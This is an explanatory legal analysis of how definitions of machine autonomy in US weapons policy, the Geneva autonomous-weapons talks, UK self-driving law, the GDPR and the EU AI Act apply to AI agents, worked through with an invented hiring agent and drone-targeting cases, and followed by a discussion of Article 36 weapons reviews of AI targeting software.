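# How Legal Definitions of Autonomy in Weapons, Vehicles, Data Protection and AI Law Apply to AI Agents

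## What an AI agent does, and what a legal definition of autonomy is for

Several bodies of law contain a test for when a machine acts on its own. US weapons policy has one for weapons that pick and attack targets, road traffic law has one for cars that drive themselves, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has one for decisions about people in which no human plays a real part. The EU AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, and American contract statutes recognise an "electronic agent" that can make deals without anybody reviewing them. The consequences of meeting these tests range from a right to human review to immunity from prosecution.

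Lawmakers wrote most of these tests of autonomy with other machines in mind, but AI agents must now be judged by them. Darous (2026) notes in *Agentic AI*, written for the French data protection authority CNIL, that "AI agent" has no universally accepted definition, so it is best to start with what such software does. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A single agent can turn down a job applicant, spend money and enter into a contract in one afternoon.

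### The agent loop

Every agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same one for software built on its Claude models. A person types an instruction. The program around the model, called the orchestration software, combines that instruction with standing rules, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is a single action in another system, such as running a command, sending an email or changing a record. The model cannot carry out the action itself, so the program does it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call.

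In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, opens two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that all pass. Nobody listed those steps in advance, and each depended on the result of the one before. Codex also has a tool only for updating a written plan, so the plan can change along the way. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, and Anthropic's kit sets no limit on steps or spending unless the developer adds one.

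People can enter this loop at several points, and the developer chooses where. In Anthropic's kit the developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, and require approval for the rest. One setting denies everything that lacks prior approval, without asking anyone. Another lets nearly everything run without asking, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. A third uses a second AI model to give approval, so an action may be approved without any person seeing it. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach.

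An agent can also pass part of the job to a sub-agent, which runs its own loop. In Anthropic's kit, the sub-agent starts without the main agent's conversation and returns only its final reply, so a person following the main conversation sees a summary of the sub-agent's work but not the steps. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost. An instruction such as "Ask me before you reject anyone" could disappear this way. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the software reloads with every request.

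### An invented hiring agent

The following invented case stays the same throughout. A company tells an agent to fill a night-shift post by Friday. The agent reads 200 applications and rejects 180 before anyone looks at them. It sends the other 20 to a manager, who approves a shortlist of 8 with one click. It spends 2,000 euros on job adverts. It uses another vendor's agent to book the interviews.

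People at the company act twice, when they give the instruction and when they click to approve the shortlist. In the agent's loop, the 180 rejections may differ from the shortlist by only one line of configuration. The company approved the rejecting tool in advance but required a person's approval for the shortlisting tool, and it could have done the reverse with the same software. The bookings are harder to supervise because they depend on a second loop, whose permissions a different firm set. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer because agents that interact across separate systems bring new risks of misalignment.

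### Automated and autonomous

In everyday speech, an automated machine repeats a fixed routine, while an autonomous one chooses for itself. The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for self-rule and first described city-states. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) contrasts this political sense with the later technical one, which developed in the context of conveyor belts and assembly lines, where people fix both the goals and the means in advance.

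*Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) starts from a distinction between automated and autonomous systems that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, drew in 2016. The Board calls a system automated if it follows "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations". An autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, based on what it knows about the world and the situation. The Board added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities.

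Lawmakers have not kept to this distinction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), on the approval of motor vehicles, defines an "automated vehicle" as one that can "move autonomously" for certain periods without continuous supervision, although the driver may still have to step in. A "fully automated vehicle" moves autonomously without any driver supervision. The regulation therefore defines "automated" in terms of "autonomously". The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses "automated" in its title and "autonomously" in its central test.

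SAE International (2021), the engineering body behind the widely used levels of driving automation, would drop the word "autonomous" altogether. Its J3016 standard notes that autonomy in jurisprudence means the capacity for self-governance, whereas even the most advanced driving system obeys its user's commands. In that sense, a truly autonomous car told to drive to work could go to the beach instead. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) answers this objection well by dividing driving into strategic (where to go), tactical (how to handle traffic) and operational (steering and braking) parts. A vehicle's autonomy concerns the tactical and operational parts, while the user still chooses the destination.

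The answer only partly applies to AI agents. The hiring company chose the destination, a post filled by Friday, but that instruction is much less specific than an address. It leaves open how many people to reject, on what grounds, and whether to spend money, and a personnel department would consider at least some of those decisions its own.

Autonomy has no single legal meaning. Casanovas and Noriega list four older senses from legal scholarship, including independence, decentralisation and a right to act at one's own discretion, and none is about machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that even for weapons there is no universally accepted definition, though most writers cite the US Department of Defense's. The EU AI Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), its phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers everything from software that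 needs confirmation for each action to software that needs none.

The choice of test changes the result. Suppose the company had used a simple filter that rejects every applicant who cannot work nights. Under the Defense Science Board's distinction, the filter is automated rather than autonomous because it follows a fixed rule. The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions depends on the absence of human involvement, a condition the filter can meet as easily as a sophisticated agent.

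### What a definition can do

A definition of autonomy can bring a system under a law, trigger a duty, or move responsibility from one person to another. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act does all three. A vehicle satisfies the Act's "self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. The government may then authorise it as an automated vehicle. Authorisation brings duties, mainly that the vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", a person generally responsible for ensuring that it still passes the test. While an authorised feature that requires a person in the vehicle is running, that person is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives.

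In its joint report with the Law Commission of England and Wales, the Scottish Law Commission called the step to self-driving a "conceptual leap". A driver using even very advanced driver assistance still bears full responsibility, but that changes once a feature counts as self-driving. The car's abilities are not enough to bring about this change: if a car could pass the test but nobody has authorised it, its occupant gets no immunity. Even with authorisation, the immunity does not cover, for example, unpaid tolls or what happens after the car has demanded that the user take over and the time for doing so has run out. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* notes that these provisions were not yet in force a year after Parliament passed the Act.

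The legal effect of a definition affects who will want to fall inside it. A motorist facing a charge wants to have been a user-in-charge, and under the Act the motorist has to prove it. A hiring company wants its decisions to fall outside the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions, so it gains if the manager's click counts as human involvement. A court that reads "autonomous" broadly therefore helps the motorist and hurts the company, which is a reason for caution about carrying a reading from one field into another.

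Some definitions have no legal effect of their own. SAE International stresses that J3016 is a taxonomy and imposes no requirements, but Fernández Llorca observes that more and more legal frameworks apply its levels.

### Five questions for any definition

Five questions bring out how a given test works and how it would treat an agent:

1. Which function does the machine take over?
2. What human involvement takes the system outside the definition?
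3. Does the test look at what the system can do, or at how people actually use it?
4. When does the test apply: at design, at activation, or at each act?
5. Who bears the consequence?

The function matters because a machine may perform one task alone but need a human for another. In the UK Act, the relevant function is control of the vehicle's motion; in the US weapons definition, it is selecting and engaging targets. SAE International assigns its levels to features, so one car can operate at different levels depending on which feature is on. The hiring agent should also be assessed function by function, because humans are involved to different degrees in rejecting candidates, shortlisting them, buying adverts and booking interviews. A single judgement about the whole agent would obscure those differences.

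Road law distinguishes a person who watches from a person on call. In the UK, a vehicle does not travel autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It can still be travelling autonomously if somebody only has to respond when the car alerts them. The manager in the hiring case fits neither description, because she neither watches the agent work nor waits for an alarm. Instead, 20 applications reach her for review and the other 180 never do. How much attention people give to such reviews is a separate, empirical question.

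What a system can do and how it is used can differ more easily in software than in cars. SAE International bases a system's level on the manufacturer's design intent, which testing alone cannot establish. A system designed to drive without supervision keeps its level on a test track even with a safety driver at the wheel, and a user who should be ready to take over keeps that role even when asleep. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". It separates autonomy from agency, which has more to do with acting on an environment through tools. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two as independent design settings. Autonomy depends on how much a human must do, and agency on which tools and data the agent can reach. Under that scheme, an agent that can move money but must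 ask permission each time has high agency and low autonomy.

The distinction is sound, but people often miss it when they measure autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score shows that a model can do a task well, not that anyone lets it work unsupervised. Design intent can also differ from use. The vendor of the hiring agent may have designed it to ask before every rejection, and the company may have switched that off. Whether the vendor's or the company's choice counts then depends on whether the test is based on design or on use.

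The timing of the test matters for a similar reason. The UK Act applies its checks at different times. Officials assess the vehicle before authorisation, the user's status depends on whether the feature is engaged, and criminal liability depends on who was in charge at the time of the act. That arrangement relies on someone being able to describe in advance how the feature operates, and where and in what circumstances it works. An agent chooses its steps during the run, and its tools may change between runs. A check on the day of release would probably miss the 2,000 euros, while checking every act would require 180 checks for the rejections alone.

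The UK Act specifies who bears the consequences. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the vehicle's continued fitness, a licensed operator must deal with problems on journeys that have no user-in-charge, and the user-in-charge keeps the remaining responsibilities. In the hiring case there are at least five candidates: the company that gave the instruction, the manager who clicked, the vendor of the agent, the developer of the model inside it, and the vendor of the booking agent. If a law defines autonomy without choosing among them, the ordinary rules of contract and fault decide who is responsible.

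## Weapons: systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention

The best-known test of machine autonomy comes from weapons policy and concerns one function, selecting and engaging targets. The two most important texts are the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, and a paragraph that governments agreed in Geneva in September 2026. The directive is an internal policy on how the American military develops and uses autonomous weapons. The Geneva paragraph, which followed more than ten years of talks, is a possible starting point for a treaty. Both texts identify which weapons need special rules, but neither prohibits autonomous weapons as such.

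### The three categories in Directive 3000.09

The directive treats a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Target selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An operator is a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so a program cannot be an operator. As Sari (2026) points out in a working paper on target selection, the judgement that the directive reserves to the operator is therefore always human.

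An operator-supervised weapon is designed so that operators can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, for example when the weapon malfunctions. It still counts as an autonomous weapon because it can fire without anyone doing anything. Under the UK road test, however, a vehicle monitored in this way falls outside the definition of autonomy. An AI agent whose user watches its live log, ready to stop it, would therefore be autonomous under the weapons test but not under the road test.

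A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition. Some fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets rather than on how sophisticated the technology is.

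The design of every covered weapon, including a semi-autonomous one, must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it when they use force. The Congressional Research Service notes that this does not require manual control, and that a 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the setting.

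The main extra requirement for an autonomous weapon is a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or intended targets requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the process for urgent military need.

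Operator-supervised weapons still count as autonomous, but they are exempt from this review if they select only equipment as targets and defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

### The tank formation that scatters

The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group". The directive defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class or type, such as a model of tank. An operator has selected the targets if they pick out one formation, but has left the selection to the machine if they order strikes on any tank of a certain model.

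Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests this boundary with a hypothetical case. Aerial reconnaissance spots a tank formation, and a brigade launches a drone swarm to strike it 20 minutes later. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks from the formation, and doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement.

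The directive settles more of this case than the article suggests. If a sensor has tracked each tank since the operator chose the group, the drones are still attacking the operator's selected targets, even though the tanks have scattered. If the drones instead search for anything that looks like the right model of tank, they are relying on a type of target, which the directive expressly says is not enough. This is true even if the search is confined to a few square kilometres, because the operator has still chosen only a type of target. The swarm is then selecting its own targets, and a weapon that can do that is autonomous.

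In a harder, intermediate case, the software finds a tank, compares it with the earlier images and calculates a 70 percent chance that it belonged to the formation. The directive sets no threshold for such a match but allows some uncertainty. Homing munitions that lock on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the military's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. That would be hard to do after 20 minutes, when the tanks have dispersed and others may be nearby. A separate design rule offers a safer course by requiring a weapon to break off or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

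The same boundary applies in the hiring case. If the manager told the agent to reject fifteen named applicants, she would have selected them herself, but an instruction to reject anyone unsuitable describes a class, so the agent selects whom to reject.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes seven kinds of system. Five are physical: unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, and unexploded ordnance. The other two are "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and systems that are not weapon systems. Agentic software could fall under either.

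The directive's cyberspace exclusion applies however autonomous the software is. An agent could break into an enemy air-defence network, work out which computers matter and shut them down without asking anyone. It would be selecting and attacking targets in the ordinary sense of those words, but the directive would not cover it. An autonomous drone that searched for and attacked the same network's radars would normally need approval from the senior officials twice.

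The exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems is harder to apply, because the directive does not define "weapon system" and instead refers to the department's dictionary of military terms. An agent that reads intelligence reports, ranks possible targets and drafts a strike plan carries no munition, so an official could classify it as planning software. The directive's categories and review would then not apply. The law of war would still govern any attack that followed, and states may have to examine such software under their duty to review new weapons.

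### The Geneva characterisation

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The forum closest to one was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 states parties, which decide by consensus, had asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of a possible instrument. The group finished during the night of 4 September, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). Paragraph 25 of its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) characterises the weapons that the report covers.

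The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from December, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description applied even if a human had set the target's parameters, or if the system was used only to injure people or damage objects. The draft allowed for later changes and for the exclusion of certain types of system.

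The group was still debating the wording when it met for its last session. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening day, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, lists requests to delete, move or rephrase "functionally integrated" and to add the notion of lethality and an element of time. South Africa wanted a system to "positively" identify its target. France supported the paragraph as it stood because it settled which systems a future instrument would cover but not what restrictions they should face.

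On the final evening, before the group adopted the report, the Chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25. The United Nations transcript of that session is also automatic and has no official status, but his main points are clear. The test is now what a system "is capable of" doing, and that phrase applies to the rest of the characterisation, including how the system engages a target. The system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. Some delegations had proposed tests of that kind, but the group did not adopt them.

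The Chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which was not in the December draft. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. It does not include a class of targets from which the system chooses, so a system that works from such a class still falls within the characterisation. The December draft had said only that setting parameters does not take a system outside the characterisation. The new phrase implies that a human choice of a particular target or group would do so.

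This is very close to the American distinction between a specific target group and a general class, including the example of a formation. Both texts would probably treat the scattered tanks the same way. A swarm that can search an area for any matching tank is selecting targets within a class.

### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

The two texts differ more over weapons that could act alone but whose users do not let them. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another under one operator. According to a Just Security article, Anduril has marketed them with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to engage each target. The article concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on its technical capacity and partly on the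 choice to let it act.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do, so a drone like the Altius could meet both definitions. Intention matters more for the senior review, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from it if nobody intends any of its modes to be autonomous. Commanders then need approval to use or modify the weapon outside the exempt categories. On the Chair's reading of the Geneva text, the drone falls within the characterisation if it can select and engage targets alone, whatever its users intend.

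A test based on a weapon's capabilities is harder to evade than one based on intentions, which can change overnight in a war and which outsiders cannot easily check. For example, STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator fully carries out the drone's strikes. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that it had been used in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts inferred that it had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. People still disagree about what happened, but an inspection of the drone could at least show what it was able to do.

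Sources can also disagree about what a weapon is able to do. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, select and strike targets without an operator. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, holds that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy, though the V2U comes closest.

A capability test also covers much more when the system is software, because an agent's capability depends largely on its permissions. The hiring agent's rejections and shortlisting would both count as autonomous under this test, but only the rejections would under a test based on how the agent is used.

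### The Review Conference of November 2026

Paragraph 25 imposes no duties by itself. Duties would come from the other elements, if states made them binding. In the December draft, these included a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. States were also to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The system was not to make significant changes to its mission parameters without human intervention, which would restrict any agent that can rewrite its own plan during a mission.

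The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, asked states to keep paragraph 25 intact and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that briefly carried troops may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

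States left the September session with different views of what they had agreed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost. Austria still wanted the text to become the basis for treaty negotiations. Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements in the text create no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

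The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. In September it had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding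 instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes them as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward". Because the conference decides by consensus, opposition from a few major powers was enough to block a treaty mandate, regardless of how many states supported one.

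### Software that assigns targets to many drones

Both definitions are hardest to apply when software selects the target and a separate drone strikes it. CSIS distinguishes autonomy on board a drone from autonomy in the orchestration software, which combines sensor feeds, keeps drones out of one another's way and assigns tasks. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and connects them through a system called Delta. Today, a strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS expects that software will soon select and engage targets without a human operator in the loop.

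If such a program directs a hundred drones and proposes a target for each, and a person approves every pairing, an operator has selected the targets and the drones are semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time for that approval. Approving forty targets with one click might satisfy the definition of semi-autonomous, but it would be hard to reconcile with the separate requirement of appropriate human judgement.

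Suppose a commander orders strikes on any armoured vehicle in a sector until nightfall, and the program picks the vehicles and sends each drone its target. A single drone is not semi-autonomous, because no human operator chose its target. It does not seem autonomous either, because it only attacks the target the program assigns. The program selects targets but has no munition, so only the program and the drones together both select and engage. The classification therefore depends on whether "weapon system", a term the directive leaves to a dictionary, means the single drone or the program and drones together.

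The sensible reading is that the whole arrangement counts as the weapon system. Otherwise a military could avoid the senior review by moving target selection to a different computer. The Geneva wording supports this reading more clearly, because it covers a combination of one or more weapons with technological components, which can include a fleet and its command software. Disputes would then centre on the meaning of "functionally integrated", since a program that sends orders through a shared interface to drones from several manufacturers is a looser combination than a missile and its seeker.

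The United States had a chance to settle the matter in its own text when a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense on 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The secretary must also notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why it was made, according to the Congressional Research Service. The definitions also matter to companies. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over, among other things, the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

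CSIS proposes to define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would include an agent "running as the software that commands" a munition. CSIS argues that the change follows the directive's logic, since the existing test already concerns the human's role in targeting and not what the system is made of. The program with a hundred drones would clearly be covered, so it would need senior approval before development and fielding, and again after any substantial change to its algorithms. If its developers updated it often, officials would repeatedly have to decide which changes were substantial.

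CSIS also describes its proposal more broadly, as covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That description is too broad, because an agent that summarises intelligence or schedules fuel deliveries can contribute to a kill without selecting or engaging anything. The proposed definition is better because it keeps the two functions that make the category meaningful, selecting and engaging targets.

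The Just Security article recommends keeping the existing categories and clarifying them. It says the Pentagon should explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and decide where "agentic warfare" belongs. Scale AI uses that term for AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps and offer commanders possible courses of action. The article opposes an overhaul, but its position is closer to CSIS's than it sounds, because it also expects autonomy to move from individual weapons to networks of connected platforms, which would strain definitions centred on the weapon.

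A small amendment to the directive, stating that a weapon system includes any software that assigns its targets, could meet most of both concerns. The program with a hundred drones would then fall under the existing categories, but an agent that only drafts options for a commander would not. The directive would still exclude cyberspace capabilities, and in cyberspace a single agent can both choose a target and attack it.

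## Weapons reviews and responsibility for software that helps choose targets

Software that falls outside every definition of an autonomous weapon may still need a legal check before soldiers use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state to determine whether using a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention autonomy, so it can cover a program that only recommends targets, even if a person approves every strike.

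### What Article 36 requires

Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty to review a weapon covers its study, development, acquisition and adoption. A state should therefore carry out an initial review when it pays a university to research a weapon, and a closer one before the weapon enters service. A state that buys a weapon must make its own assessment and cannot rely on the manufacturer's word or another state's review.

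Reviewers first ask whether a specific rule bans or restricts the item, and then whether forces can use it within the general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They apply every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. They consider normal or expected use, not possible misuse. They can also approve an item with conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that tells fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions.

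More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined, yet both review new weapons. The US does so as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. The ICRC, by contrast, derives a duty to review from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to "respect and to ensure respect" for their rules. Buchan accepts a narrower version, in which a state must check a weapon only before fielding it and only for compliance with humanitarian law. That version is easier to defend. A state can hardly ensure respect for the law with a weapon whose legality it never examined, but the duty to "ensure respect" does not obviously require a review as early as the research contract.

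### Weapon, means or method

The Protocol does not define its three terms. A weapon is usually understood as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which are acts of violence against the adversary. Some states also count cyber operations that disable networks or delete data as attacks. In those states' view, an agent that breaks into an air-defence network and shuts it down is a weapon and needs a review, although the American directive on autonomous weapons excludes such agents.

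A means of warfare is equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way forces use weapons or means, such as sending drones in swarms.

Buchan classes targeting software as a means of warfare. His examples are three Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza. Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes, and Gospel picks out buildings and other structures. People make the final decision to attack, but all three systems shape what the army attacks. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify. This reading is convincing because the test concerns what the equipment contributes to an attack, and human approval does not remove that contribution. A 2022 post on the ICRC's blog goes further and proposes reviewing "technologies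 of warfare" in general. That would close gaps, but the category has no obvious limit.

Whether software is labelled a weapon or weapon system matters most in the United States, which reviews only those two categories. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it, whereas in Lavender people break the chain. He also quotes a 1979 US Army regulation that limited a weapon system to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". Under that definition, American policy would not require a legal review of a program that proposes a thousand targets a day.

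### New models and new permissions

Article 36 is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which might draft emails in one office and rank targets in another. According to Buchan, if a state develops surveillance software for law enforcement, the duty to review it arises once the state decides on a military use. By the same reasoning, a language model would need no review as a consumer product, but a targeting system built on it would, and reviewers would have to examine the model as a component. The Netherlands and Switzerland take this approach to sensors, treating a targeting sensor installed in a missile system as part of the review of that missile. A single review of the model for all military purposes would reveal little, because the same model could be harmless in scheduling and dangerous in targeting.

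It is also hard to decide when a modified system counts as new and needs another review. Buchan argues that only a material change calls for one. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not count, but changing cyber-defence software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks does. Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, and Britain's published position is that any change in use or capability leads to further review.

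For an agent, a new tool permission can work like the change in the cyber-defence example. Suppose a planning agent may draft a strike order but not send it, and an administrator then lets it send orders. The model and the screen look the same, but the agent now does a different job. In the hiring case, changing the shortlisting tool from "ask first" to "allow" has a similar effect. Under Buchan's test, a permission that moves the agent closer to an attack should trigger a new review, and one that lets it read another weather feed probably should not.

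It is less clear whether a model update requires a new review. A vendor may replace the model without adding any functions, but the new version may weigh the same evidence differently. A full review of every update would be slow enough to tempt armies to skip it. A workable compromise would be to repeat the original review's tests after each update and call the lawyers back if the results move beyond a limit they set in advance.

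### Testing software whose behaviour depends on its instructions

Buchan lists several reasons why tests may mislead reviewers of AI systems. Developers cannot always explain a result, so a good score may be partly luck. Training data may not resemble the battlefield. A system that keeps learning after release may no longer behave as it did in the test. An enemy can also disguise objects, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the Geneva expert group, Stop Killer Robots cautioned that realistic simulations can indicate the behaviour only of simpler, deterministic systems.

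Agents complicate weapons reviews because their behaviour depends on the wording of the instruction, the documents they read and the results their tools return. Two officers who phrase the same order differently may get different target lists, so an agent's passing a test with one set of prompts is weak evidence that it will pass with another. Reviewers can still fix the tools, permissions, geographical area and data sources, and vary the other conditions, for example by testing the agent with badly worded orders, contradictory records and out-of-date images. Use of the agent is then restricted to the range they tested, which fits the treaty's wording, "some or all circumstances".

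If developers cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan proposes that reviewers restrict it to defence or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If those limits are not enough, the military must not deploy it. States usually keep their reviews confidential, so outsiders will seldom learn what a state decided.

### The American senior review

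The senior review under Directive 3000.09 is separate from the legal review, which covers only whether a weapon is lawful. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it added a flowchart and a permanent working group to advise the officials. Experts told Breaking Defense that this made approval easier to obtain, because programme managers could now see what they had to do. The senior review does not cover laboratory work or field experiments, and the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at those stages at the time.

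Little is public about how often the Pentagon has used the procedure. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The outlet inferred that either no programme had met the criteria or officials had waived the requirement. In January 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. Software that only proposes targets would not need the review anyway, because it cannot engage them.

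### What the Geneva elements would add

The draft that the Geneva expert group took into its last session in 2026 went further than Article 36 on testing. According to the ICRC, it called for testing and evaluation in realistic and variable operational environments, and for target identification, selection and engagement to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also included specific measures to put human judgement and control into practice, and requirements for traceability and explainability. Delegations made late changes to the draft, so the text they adopted may differ.

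The version that delegates discussed in March already included legal reviews. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that Article 36 requires these reviews and asked for the other safeguards to become legal requirements too. Türkiye's reservation that the elements create no new duties hardly affects reviews for states party to Protocol I, which must conduct them anyway. The reservation matters more for the detailed provisions on testing and control, and for states outside the Protocol.

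Traceability would help establish whether AI contributed to a strike. A US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, reports that the military now says it cannot tell whether AI assisted that one. However, the Geneva elements concern weapons that can select and engage targets without an operator, so they might not cover software that leaves the decision to an operator.

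### The strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other accounts give at least 175 dead. US officials have told several news outlets that American forces carried out the attack. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand in July, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

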